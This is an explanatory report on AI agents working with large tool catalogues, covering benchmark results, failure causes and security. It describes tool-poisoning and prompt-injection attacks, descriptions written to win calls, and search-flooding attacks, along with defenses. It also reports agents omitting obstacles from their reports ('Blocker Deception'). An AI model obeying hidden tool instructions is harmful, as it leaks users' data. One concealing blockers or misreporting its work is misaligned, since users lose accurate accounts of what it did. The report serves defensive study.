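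These results provide little evidence about very large catalogues. The main agent kept all the tools for its task, so delegation did not shorten its tool list, and the benchmark has no condition that adds extra tools to that list. Comparing one agent that holds 1,000 tools with a main agent that holds none and delegates instead would directly test the benefit of a shorter list.

Delegation also loses information, because the main agent usually gets only a summary of the sub-agent's work. In a task about teaching assistants' workloads, GPT-5.6 Sol's data-analyst sub-agent stopped after a few steps and returned a summary that left out necessary details. The sub-agents that wrote the spreadsheet, notes and email all relied on that summary, and the task failed after 41 steps. The same model had solved it alone in 21. Ding and colleagues attribute 33 of the 45 tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol lost, and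 14 of Claude's 22, to errors that passed from one agent to another in this way. A sub-agent can also catch errors if its job is to check the work. Such checking accounted for 7 of the 20 tasks that Qwen gained.

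## How often do agents finish real tasks with large toolsets?

An agent can choose the right tool at every step and still fail its task, for example by misreading a result or stopping too early. When the host supplies a short list of tools, the leading models of 2026 complete nearly nine out of ten tasks on a well-known benchmark. Agents complete far fewer tasks when they have to find a long chain of tools themselves, although researchers have tested this mostly on smaller or older models.

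### MCP-Atlas

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,000 tasks on 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. Experts wrote and solved every task. The requests never name a server or a tool. For each task, the model receives 6 to 37 tools, 15 on average. It needs about four of them, and the rest are plausible distractors. Nearly every task requires tools from at least two servers.

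In one task, a user asks for the abstract of a 2024 advertising paper by Jane Castleman. The user also wants the start date and locality of the company's campaign with the highest engagement rate. The agent has to search a library of research papers, find the campaign records in a Notion database, and notice that three campaigns are tied.

The benchmark divides the correct answer into separate factual claims, five in this case. A language model scores the agent's answer 1, 0.5 or 0 on each claim, and the agent passes if the average is at least 0.75. Only the final answer counts, so the agent can reach it by any route. A passing answer may not be fully correct. If a task has four claims, an agent can get one completely wrong and still pass.

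GPT-5 scored 44.5 percent when the data company Scale AI launched the benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.5 later took the lead with 62.3 percent. In April 2026, Scale AI upgraded the model that does the scoring, added retries for temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a budget of 100 tool calls. Opus 4.5 now scores 69.8 percent, so part of the rise since launch probably comes from these changes. The table shows scores under the new rules from Scale AI's leaderboard, as of October 2026.

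| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% |
| Qwen3.8 | 84.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.8% |

The leaderboard had no scores for GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, and Bandi and colleagues found that using a different judge model could change a score by 2 to 5 points. MCP-Atlas can therefore no longer rank the leading models reliably, even though the best of them still fails about one task in eight. Some of those failures may come mainly from changes to the live servers after the experts wrote the answers.

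Half of the tasks are public, along with their answers, and most models score higher on that half. For OpenAI's models, the average gap between the public and private halves was 8.4 points. A score on the public half alone therefore shouldn't be compared with one on the full set, though the gap doesn't prove that the models had seen the answers.

### Toolathlon

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *The Tool Decathlon* (Toolathlon), from 32 applications with 604 tools. The host loads every tool on the servers a task needs, which gives the model 28 to 128 tools, 70 on average. In two thirds of the 108 tasks, the applications or files start with realistic data, such as a course with dozens of students.

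One task is to grade homework that students emailed. The agent downloads each student's Python file, runs it, and enters a grade of 10 in the course system if it works and 0 if it doesn't. If a student has sent several files, only the latest counts. Other requests are vaguer, and the agent has to infer what the user wants from existing records.

Each task has its own scoring script, which checks the final state of the applications. An agent would presumably fail the homework task if it got a single grade wrong. The table shows the results at launch in October 2025, when each model attempted every task three times.

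| Model | Average success rate | Solved at least once in three attempts | Solved all three times (pass^3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.6% | 51.9% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5 | 30.6% | 43.5% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.2% | 39.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 20.1% | 27.8% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 21.3% | 2.8% |

Sonnet 4.5 scores 59.5 percent on MCP-Atlas, 21 points more than on Toolathlon. Toolathlon has longer tool lists and stricter scoring, and many of its tasks require the agent to change records as well as look things up. The comparison can't show which of these differences matters most. Most models also succeeded less often when tools returned long results, even though the tasks were often as simple as comparing prices. Long results appeared in roughly 15 to 35 percent of attempts, depending on the model.

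When Toolathlon launched, the best models scored far below the maximum. Newer models have since replaced all those in the table, so these scores don't show how much current models could still improve. OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Astra don't include Toolathlon or MCP-Atlas.

Other tests of office work suggest that current models still fail often. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports results for HANDBOOK.md, a benchmark in which agents use internal tools and MCP servers while following company policy. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 52.3 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 47.1. On the 122 professional tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a Gemini 4 model had the best result, 45.9 percent, and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6 percent. These tests are only a rough guide to tool use, because an agent can also fail them by misapplying a policy or lacking professional knowledge.

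### When agents have to find the tools

MCP-Atlas and Toolathlon give the model the tools it needs. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) tests whether agents can find the right tools for 95 tasks in a catalogue of 527 tools on 70 servers. Its developers started with 5,588 server configurations and removed those that required an access key. This makes the test easy to repeat, but it probably excludes many of the commercial services that a company would connect.

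PlanBench-XL, the benchmark of retail tasks, shows more clearly how much success depends on finding tools. Mazhar and colleagues tested three models that used MCP-Zero to search a shared catalogue of 1,897 tools. The table compares those results with the same models' scores when they had only the tools they needed. The PlanBench-XL figures are success rates, and the MCP-Atlas figures are average claim scores.

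| Model | PlanBench-XL, needed tools only → search | MCP-Atlas, needed tools only → search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 76 → 19 | 66 → 60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 → 37 | 72 → 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 100 → 32 | 78 → 79 |

Searching hurt performance much more on PlanBench-XL, probably because its tasks require long chains of tools. Both benchmarks used the same catalogue, so its size alone can't explain the difference. PlanBench-XL's scoring is also stricter, since an agent must call every required tool correctly as well as give the right answer.

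Finding the tools was the main obstacle on the full set of 327 retail tasks. GPT-6 Luna with BRIA found a complete chain of tools for only 83 tasks, but it solved 82 percent of those. Without a complete chain, no search method solved more than 12 percent of tasks.

Esfandiarpoor and colleagues tested agents with a much larger catalogue of 18,505 tools. On everyday tasks in a simulated software company, GPT-5 did almost as well when it searched for tools as when it was given hand-picked ones. Smaller models benefited less from search. But even the strongest models failed almost completely on the hardest tasks in Microsoft's Azure cloud, such as repairing a broken web application. Sometimes they misdiagnosed the fault, which a better search can't correct. Other times they overlooked other solutions when one failed, or made only part of the necessary change. However, there were only seven of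 these tasks, and the models date from 2025.

### Where agents go wrong

Bandi and colleagues used an automated diagnosis to assign one main cause to each of about 6,900 failures on MCP-Atlas. The table shows each cause's share of failures for all 20 models combined and for two of the newest.

| Main cause of failure | All models | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped too early | 18.7% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
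| Misunderstood the task | 15.1% | 13.9% | 23.4% |
| Combined the results wrongly | 12.0% | 25.0% | 19.8% |
| Called no tools | 10.5% | 9.1% | 13.0% |
| Failed to recover from an error | 10.3% | 12.0% | 4.6% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 9.0% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Misread a tool result | 7.6% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Wrote faulty arguments | 6.9% | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Invented facts | 4.1% | 7.9% | 1.0% |
| Made a logical error | 4.1% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
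| Broke a condition in the request | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Opus 4.7 failed about 210 of every 1,000 tasks. The main cause was choosing the wrong tool in about 4 of those failures and passing faulty arguments to a tool in about 25. In these tests, the model chose from a list of about 15 tools that always included the right ones. In DynamicMCPBench, agents never reached a needed tool in 32 percent of failures and did not finish gathering evidence in 49 percent.

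Some models failed without calling any tools. OpenAI's o3 Pro, an older reasoning model, did this in 40 percent of its failures, although every task required outside information. Other models started well but stopped too early, which was the main cause of 43 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures and 41 percent of GPT-5.4's.

Bandi and colleagues conclude that the newest models rarely stop too early and now fail mainly when they combine what they have found. Three models from different developers, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, have nearly identical rates of early stopping, between 3.6 and 3.8 percent, while no other model is below 11 percent. A change in the automated diagnosis could explain part of that gap, so the conclusion is somewhat uncertain.

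#### Tools that don't exist

A model can call a tool that isn't in its list or anywhere in the catalogue. The host can't carry out such a call, so it returns an error. Li, Zhao and colleagues found in Toolathlon that the leading models rarely invented tool names, but every model made calls to real tools that ended in an error, for example because an argument was wrong or a file didn't exist.

A model's rate of such failed calls had no clear relationship to its overall success rate. An error message can tell the model which input a tool expects, so the next call may work. Li, Zhao and colleagues think that invented names are more likely to affect the final score. For most models, attempts with a tool error still succeeded less often than those without one, though harder tasks may also produce more errors.

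#### Capabilities that only seem to be missing

An agent may also conclude that it can't do something even though a suitable tool is available. In the advertising task, GLM-4.5 found the paper and its abstract, then looked for the campaign records in a store of company facts. That store covered only construction companies, so the model told the user it couldn't find any campaign data. GPT-5 found the records in the Notion database and passed.

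There is no good estimate of how common this mistake is. The MCP-Atlas diagnosis has no category for it, so a case like this one could have been counted as stopping too early or choosing the wrong tool. The mistake is probably more common with tool search, because a poor query can return nothing.

### Searching without end

An agent may also keep trying tools without learning much from the results. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents explore 28 commands whose names reveal nothing about what they do. A command that reads a file, for example, might be named `fn_32e7` and take an input called `arg_0`. The agent has to learn what each command does by trying it, and then complete five tasks in a row with a limited number of actions for each.

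Some tests swapped the names of a portion of the commands, such as half, between tasks, made commands fail at random with a timeout message, or required the agent to finish a sequence within a few steps. The table shows how often the models completed all five tasks.

| Condition | Average of 15 models | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Meaningless names | 32% | 100% | 100% |
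| Meaningless names that change | 23% | 100% | 90% |
| Meaningless names and random timeouts | 26% | 100% | 85% |
| Meaningless names and step limits | 19% | 70% | 65% |
| All of these together | 3% | 0% | 25% |

Most of the fall from 93 to 3 percent came from removing the names, though the two strongest models in the table could handle that change. Even with every difficulty combined, Sonnet 5 solved 2.85 of the five tasks on average, so its score of zero understates its ability.

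How agents reacted to changed names is more revealing than their scores. Suppose an agent has learned that `a` reads files, `b` lists folders and `c` tests the network. After the change, it calls `a` to read a file and gets a network test. Its notes show that `c` used to run the network test, so it should try `c` next. If `c` now lists folders, it should try `b`, which used to do that and now reads files. This way, the agent doesn't have to test any command that kept its old name.

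Toh and colleagues found that agents kept testing assumptions that no longer held, or tried one command after another, instead of using this method. Longer reasoning raised the models' scores, but mainly because they tried more commands, and it used far more tokens. A persistent memory raised the completion rate of four models by an average of 6 to 14 points, depending on the condition.

Real tools seldom have meaningless names, and Toh and colleagues intended the test as a worst case. An agent can also feasibly try every command when there are 28 and they only look things up. Trying every tool in a catalogue of 1,000 would be slow, and it could do damage if some of them delete records or send messages.

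Agents can also search for tools for too long. Mazhar and colleagues tested FitText, a method that lets an agent keep refining its description of the tool it needs. On PlanBench-XL, agents using it reached their search limit in 52 to 68 of 75 attempts, depending on the model, and solved at most 12 percent of the tasks. A limit stops the searching eventually, but the agent still needs to recognize when another search is unlikely to help.

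### What agents tell users when they are blocked

Suppose an agent has to update a budget from this month's invoices, but the accounting tool rejects its login. It can ask for help, deliver a partial budget and explain what is missing, or fill the gap with last month's figures and report that the work is finished. The last option is the most harmful, because the user has no reason to check the numbers.

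OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. Added instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. Developers who use the models outside Codex may need to write similar instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under "Blocker Deception".

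Other kinds of honesty have improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was about a third as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to make false statements about what it could do. So a model may describe its abilities accurately and still leave out what went wrong during a particular task.

A benchmark that scores only the correct content of an answer can't distinguish an agent that reports missing information from one that silently omits it. GLM-4.5 told its user that it hadn't found the campaign data, and it received zero for the three missing claims, the same score it would have received if it had left them out without saying so. In a deployed agent, the host has a record of every failed call. It could provide some protection by listing these failures alongside the model's answer, although the list would also include errors that the agent had already fixed.

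### Long chains and repeated attempts

Small error rates add up over a long task. If each step has the same chance p of succeeding, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the result, the chance of finishing n steps is:

```
chance of finishing = p^n

0.98^10 = 0.82
0.98^50 = 0.36
```

An agent that gets 98 percent of its steps right would complete 82 percent of ten-step tasks and 36 percent of fifty-step tasks.

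Real agents' success rates differ from this calculation because agents can notice and fix their mistakes. If an agent fixes a share r of its errors, the chance that a step ends correctly rises from p to p + (1 − p) × r. The table shows the effect for an agent that initially gets 98 percent of its steps right.

| Share of errors repaired | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 36% |
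| Half | 90% | 61% |
| Four fifths | 96% | 82% |

In a fifty-step task, repairing four fifths of the errors more than doubles the success rate. But the agent has to notice an error before it can repair it. A call that returns "missing field: customer ID" is easy to correct. If a search returns the record of another customer with the same name, every later call may work and the agent may never discover the mistake. Extra steps can also be checks that catch errors, so a longer attempt isn't always riskier.

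In Toolathlon, Li, Zhao and colleagues divided the tasks into three groups by the average number of turns models took. Success was generally lower on longer tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both did better on the longest group than on the middle one. The researchers suggest that agents often failed because they stopped before exploring enough, which would make some failed attempts short.

Repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average success rate of 38.6 percent on Toolathlon. If every task had been equally difficult and the attempts independent, it would have solved about 6 percent of tasks in all three attempts and 77 percent at least once. It actually solved 20 percent in all three and 52 percent at least once. It never solved nearly half of the tasks and had mixed results on about 31 percent.

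Retrying can help only with tasks in the mixed group, and only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. It is also unsafe for tasks that place orders or send messages. For routine work, a company can run each type of task many times in a test environment and automate only the types that the agent completes consistently.

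## Can a tool's author or a tool's output steer the agent?

Both a tool's author and its output can steer the agent, because the model chooses tools from text their authors wrote and then reads whatever the tools return. Some of this influence is accidental, as when a model prefers one of several equally good weather services. But authors can also write descriptions to get their tools called more often, and attackers can hide instructions in a tool's definition or output. In published tests, the most resistant models follow almost none of these hidden instructions, and the least resistant follow about half. Tool search keeps most hostile tools away from the model, but attackers can also try to manipulate the search ranking.

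### Bias among equivalent tools

A model's preference among equally good tools matters mainly to their providers, especially if they charge per request. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein and colleagues measured how evenly seven models divided their calls among such tools. They used ten groups of five interchangeable web APIs, for jobs such as translation and weather forecasts, and 100 requests per group. They calculated the bias in each group like this:

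```
bias = ½ × the sum, over all tools in the group, of
       |the tool's share of the calls − an equal share|
```

With five tools, an equal share is 20 percent. If one tool got 60 percent of the calls and the others got 10 percent each, the bias would be 0.4, because 40 percent of the calls would have to go to a different tool to make the shares equal. A model that always picked the same tool would score 0.8.

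On average, the seven models scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Five of them, all from different developers, mostly favored the same tools, so their preferences wouldn't cancel out across the market. A provider could lose business from most agents at once even if its service was as good as its rivals'. The models in the study are now old, and larger ones were less biased than smaller ones, so current figures may be lower.

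A close match between the request and the tool's description was the best predictor of a model's choice, but the features the researchers measured explained less than 40 percent of the variation. Training data may explain some of the rest. When the team gave Qwen3-8B extra training on text about one language-detection tool, that tool's share of calls rose from 0.6 to 12.8 percent. A provider that appears often in training data may have an advantage that a rival can't match by editing its tool's description.

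Blankenstein and colleagues reduced the bias by having a small model list the tools that could handle the request, then picking one at random. The small model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, and it found 89 percent of the suitable ones. This made GPT-4.1 mini's choices much more even. However, the method requires an extra model call, and a random choice makes sense only if the tools are equivalent in price, speed and privacy.

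Shuffling the list uses fewer resources, but it removes only the advantage of being listed first. A host that runs its own tool search can shuffle the results without losing its cache, whereas shuffling the definitions at the top of every request would lose it.

### Descriptions written to win calls

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested how much tool authors can increase the use of their tools by promoting them in the descriptions. They gave models two copies of the same tool, edited the description of one, and ran each request with the copies in both orders. Adding one promotional sentence made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use the edited copy more than seven times as often as the original. Combining several edits raised this to more than eleven times. Across ten models, the most effective single type of edit led models to use the edited copy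 correctly in 82 percent of cases and the original in 7 percent.

These edits hardly affected the task, because both copies did the same thing. Promotion harms the user when the promoted tool is worse, as it sometimes was in Wang's tests of sales language.

Newer models aren't always better at resisting misleading tool descriptions. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks on WebMCP, a way for web pages to offer tools to agents. One kind of misleading description led Claude Opus 4.6 to call the malicious tool in 38 percent of attempts, down from 75 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But GPT-5.4 called it in 78 percent, slightly more than GPT-4o. Two other attacks exploited the way pages register their tools, which a model can't fix, and they succeeded 94 and 100 percent of the time on the newer models.

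Banning promotion would be difficult because it overlaps with good documentation. Tools with clearer descriptions also got more calls in the test by Wang and colleagues, and a user would probably want authors to write such descriptions. A host could have a model rewrite all descriptions in the same neutral style, keeping statements about what each tool does and dropping claims that it is the best. Little evidence supports this approach. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites a study by Singh and Mittal in which the same protective change to a prompt had opposite effects on different models. A host would therefore have to test any rewriting with the model it uses and check that the rewriting removes no useful detail.

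### Hidden instructions

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that the model reads, to make it act against the user's wishes. When the instructions are in a tool's definition, researchers call this tool poisoning. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack in April 2025 by making the popular applications Claude Desktop and Cursor leak data.

MCP prevents servers from seeing into one another, but the model reads the tool definitions from all of them together. A poisoned definition from a weather server could therefore lead the model to open a private file with a second server's tool and send it to the attacker with a third's, even if the model never calls the weather tool. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) cites an automated attack of this kind that succeeded 84 percent of the time.

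Tool results are a further risk because even trustworthy tools return text written by strangers. An email tool returns whatever the sender wrote, and a bug-report tool returns whatever someone posted. A company that has checked every server it uses can still receive hidden instructions in that text.

#### The latest test of poisoned MCP tools

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models with 45 attacks, most of them in tool descriptions. They repeated the tests in 12 frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents. In each run, the agent had an ordinary task, five legitimate tools for files and web requests, and one or more tools from a malicious server. A file in its workspace contained a secret. An attack succeeded if the agent read a planted file or made a call that contained the secret or the attacker's address.

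Overall, 22.9 percent of attacks succeeded, but the rate varied enormously between models. The table shows 12 of the 18.

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
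| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

A low rate doesn't always mean that the model recognized the attack. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how often the agents completed their tasks without poisoned tools, so some models may have scored well partly because they made few successful calls of any kind. The evidence that Opus 4.8 recognized the attack is stronger, since it refused explicitly in 223 runs and cited the poisoned description. But a model can recognize an attack and still make the harmful call, as Sonnet 5 did in four of its ten failures after identifying the prompt injection.

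Only 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks delivered the secret to the researchers' stand-in for the attacker's server. This count understates the danger, because in about half of the successful attacks the model passed the attacker's address to one of the malicious server's own tools. In this test those tools only recorded the call, but a real attacker's tool could have done more.

More capable models are not necessarily safer. MCPTox, an earlier benchmark with 1,348 malicious cases on 45 real servers, found that they were often easier to exploit, according to *Weighing the Envelope*. In the newer test, twice as many attacks succeeded against Mistral Large 3 as against its predecessor, while far fewer succeeded against Anthropic's newer models than against its older ones. The difference probably comes from how each developer trains its models to resist attacks. All 45 attacks in the newer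 test build on published techniques, so some models may also have been trained on similar ones and could do worse against a new kind.

The choice of framework mattered much less. In nine of the 12 frameworks, between 23 and 26 percent of attacks succeeded, and none of the 12 checked the content of tool descriptions. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6 percent, because it does not allow two tools with the same name, and 14 of the attacks reused the name of a legitimate tool. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6 percent, but only because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the models requested. The highest rate, 34.4 percent, was in smolagents, where the model writes code to call its tools. Shaikh and Montaruli attribute this to smolagents presenting tools as commented Python code and checking calls only lightly. This is a reason to retest an agent's resistance after switching it to code mode.

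### The developers' own results

OpenAI distinguishes direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, from indirect attacks, in which malicious instructions arrive through a tool. Indirect attacks succeed more often. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks and 3.77 percent of indirect ones. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models failed on 3.32 and 2.94 percent of indirect attacks.

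A 3.77 percent success rate is low for one attempt, but an attacker may be able to make many. If attempts were independent, at least one of 20 would succeed 54 percent of the time. But attempts with similar text would probably tend to succeed or fail together. The rates also come from attacks designed to be difficult, so they don't show how often attacks affect ordinary users.

A model's resistance to attack may also depend on how information reaches it. The security company NeuralTrust reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 for robustness against attacks through connectors, which link it to outside services, but 0.910 against attacks through function calls, the general mechanism developers use for their own tools.

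The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5 resisted prompt injection in all 129 scenarios of Anthropic's browser test. With so few scenarios, the true failure rate on similar attacks could still plausibly be as high as about 2 percent. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0 percent of cases against Opus 5, compared with 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8. These figures can't be used to rank Anthropic's models against OpenAI's, because the companies used different attacks.

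Much of the improvement comes from training models on simulated attacks. OpenAI built a model called GPT-Red that sends an attack, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI then trains its production models on these attacks. The company says this method reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's failures sixfold on its hardest test of direct attacks. It also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. But The Decoder notes that OpenAI has acknowledged the problem may never be fully solved.

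### What tool search changes

If a host loads its whole catalogue of 1,000 tools and one definition is poisoned, the model reads that definition on every request. With tool search, the model reads it only if it ranks high enough in the results for a query. Suppose that happens in 2 percent of tasks, and the model follows the poisoned instructions half the time it reads them. The attack would then succeed in 1 percent of tasks, compared with 50 percent when the host loads everything.

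This protection is incomplete. A poisoned definition stays in the conversation after a search returns it, and can affect later steps. The model also sees some text written by server authors without searching, such as server instructions in Claude Code and namespace descriptions in OpenAI's design. Hostile text in either place would reach the model on every request.

An attacker can also try to fill the search results with hostile tools. Jawad and Brunel (2026) tested this in *ToolFlood* on a catalogue of 11,759 tools, using an embedding search that returned five. When they added 200 hostile tools that didn't target particular requests, the models chose one of them at most 1 percent of the time, so the search was an effective barrier to such tools.

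Targeted tools were far more successful. For each of ten kinds of task, Jawad and Brunel added an average of 145 hostile tools, about 1.2 percent of the catalogue. These took all five places for 91 percent of the requests that the researchers hadn't used to prepare the attack. The models chose a hostile tool about 95 percent of the time. Even with only five hostile tools, GPT-4o mini chose one 64 percent of the time.

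A stronger model has little advantage if every tool it sees is hostile. In this test, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini did about equally badly. A current model might find the results suspicious and search again, but the test scored only the choice that followed the search. Each attack targeted one kind of task, so taking over a whole catalogue would need many more tools.

Returning more search results helped only when the attacker hadn't planned for it. When the search returned five tools, an attack designed for five filled the whole list for 82 percent of requests, and the model chose a hostile tool 92 percent of the time. When the search returned ten, the same attack's figures fell to 52 and 80 percent. An attack designed for ten results, using about twice as many hostile tools, was nearly as successful as the original attack had been against five.

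#### Protecting the ranking

Jawad and Brunel then tried six defenses against 100 hostile tools. In the table, the second column can be lower than the third because the model sometimes chose no tool.

| Defense | Model chose a hostile tool | All five results hostile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Filter for prompt injection | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Keyword search combined with embeddings | 84.2% | 85.6% |
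| Removing near-duplicates | 83.6% | 74.6% |
| Reranking for variety | 74.6% | 40.2% |
| Ranking partly by reputation | 68.8% | 56.2% |
| At most two tools per publisher | 41.4% | 0.0% |

The filter had no effect because the hostile tools contained no instructions for it to find and looked like ordinary tools that suited the request. The limit on tools per publisher worked best, but the researchers had published all the hostile tools from one account. The limit would protect much less in a registry where opening more accounts is easy. The reputation test also favored the defense, because every honest tool had a perfect reputation and every hostile tool had a poor one. A new but honest provider would rank badly under such a rule.

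### Checking tools before and after approval

Most public registries do little to keep hostile tools out. Jawad and Brunel report that anyone with a free GitHub account or a cheap web domain can publish in the large open registries, which generally act on abuse only after someone has used the tool. A company can instead keep its own catalogue of reviewed servers. An attacker would then have to compromise a publisher the company already trusts, or get a malicious server past the review. A reviewed catalogue removes the easiest route for an attack like ToolFlood, though there is no good measurement of how much it lowers the risk.

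#### Scanning descriptions

Automated scanning can support a review, though it misses many attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It caught 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. In six of those nine, the flagged text was an instruction to use a related tool instead, which is often good advice. Some of the missed attacks were not in descriptions, so a scanner would also have to check tool results.

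More elaborate detectors examine the model's internals. Shaikh and Montaruli cite MindGuard, which uses attention to detect poisoned definitions, and 94 to 99 percent of its alarms were correct. MindGuard needs access to those internals, so a company that rents a commercial model can't install it. But model providers can run their own filters. In dozens of the runs with Claude Fable 5, the provider's content filter stopped the request before the model produced any output, and the study excluded these runs from the success rate.

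#### Pinning and signing

A server can also become malicious after a company has approved it. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported such a case in `postmark-mcp`, an unofficial package for sending email through the service Postmark. Earlier versions had worked normally, but an update secretly copied every outgoing email to an outside address.

Pinning guards against some such changes. The host stores a fingerprint of each approved definition, a short string computed from its text, and blocks the tool if the fingerprint changes. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend this but did not measure its effect. Pinning the definition would probably not have caught the Postmark package, because the harmful change was in the code and the definition could stay the same. Pinning the package version would have prevented the update from installing automatically. The host can't pin the code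 of a server that runs on someone else's machine.

A digital signature shows who published a tool definition and that nobody has altered it since. This makes it harder to impersonate a known company, but a dishonest publisher can still sign a poisoned definition.

#### Who is responsible

The organizations that could add these checks disagree about whose job it is. Shaikh and Montaruli reported five weaknesses to four organizations, which rejected all five reports. The maintainers of MCP's software development kit replied that hosts should review tool calls. LangChain, whose framework is among the most widely used, replied that its library is supposed to pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft replied that its documentation for AutoGen, another framework, treats MCP servers as trusted.

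Microsoft's position is reasonable for a server that a developer wrote or carefully reviewed, since installing any malicious software is dangerous. It is less convincing for an agent with dozens of servers from different suppliers. A user who trusts a weather server to report the weather hasn't agreed to let its author direct the tools that read private files.

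## How does a large catalogue change the harm an agent can do?

A large catalogue gives an agent more ways to do harm, because every tool adds something the agent can read or change. Tool search hides most of the tools from the model at any one time, but the agent can still find and use them. Researchers have measured parts of the problem, such as how many tools can make changes and how well models follow rules in long sessions. That larger catalogues lead to more harm is mostly inferred from how these systems work.

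### What the agent can reach

A model can still find and call a tool after the host has deferred it. An agent with 1,000 deferred tools and a shortlist of five can therefore do anything the 1,000 tools allow, given enough searches.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security teams, defines an agent's reachable surface as the data it can access, the actions it can take and the places it can send things. The agent's effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible after security controls have blocked what they can. Deferred loading changes neither, since it only affects what the model sees first.

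Many of the tools available to agents can change things as well as read them. For the UK AI Security Institute study *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them into three kinds, and human experts agreed with 81 percent of the labels they checked.

| Kind of tool | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
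|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | search for event tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | work through a research question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | send cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools rose from 27 percent of downloads to 65 percent over the period. Much of the growth came from general tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

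Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because Stein had figures for about a fifth of the servers, and those figures count installations whether or not an agent ever called the tools. The share of published tools that can change something is more reliable. At that share, a catalogue of 1,000 public tools would contain about 360 such tools, although a company could choose to connect far fewer.

### Some mistakes cost far more than others

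Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls and picks the wrong tool in 1 percent of them. Most of these ten mistakes are harmless, such as searching the wrong database. But suppose 5 percent of wrong picks are destructive, such as deleting a record that the user wanted to archive:

```
destructive events per call = share of wrong picks × share of those that destroy something
                            = 0.01 × 0.05
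                            = 0.0005, or one in 2,000 calls
```

The agent's 99 percent accuracy does not measure the harm from deleting the record. The table compares this agent with a less accurate one that has access to fewer destructive tools. The assumed cost is $1 for an ordinary mistake and $10,000 for a destructive one.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with the right tool | 99% | 98% |
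| Wrong picks that are destructive | 5% | 1% |
| Calls per destructive event | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected cost per 1,000 calls | $5,010 | $2,020 |

Agent B makes twice as many mistakes as agent A, but its mistakes cost less than half as much in total. A company that compared the two by accuracy would choose agent A, which is the wrong choice. Testing might not reveal the problem, because agent A has a 78 percent chance of getting through 500 calls without destroying anything.

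These percentages are invented, but a larger catalogue could plausibly raise both of agent A's. More tools mean more similar tools, which several experiments have linked to wrong picks. A harmless tool is also more likely to have a name similar to that of a destructive one. This second effect is an inference, and it depends on which tools a company adds.

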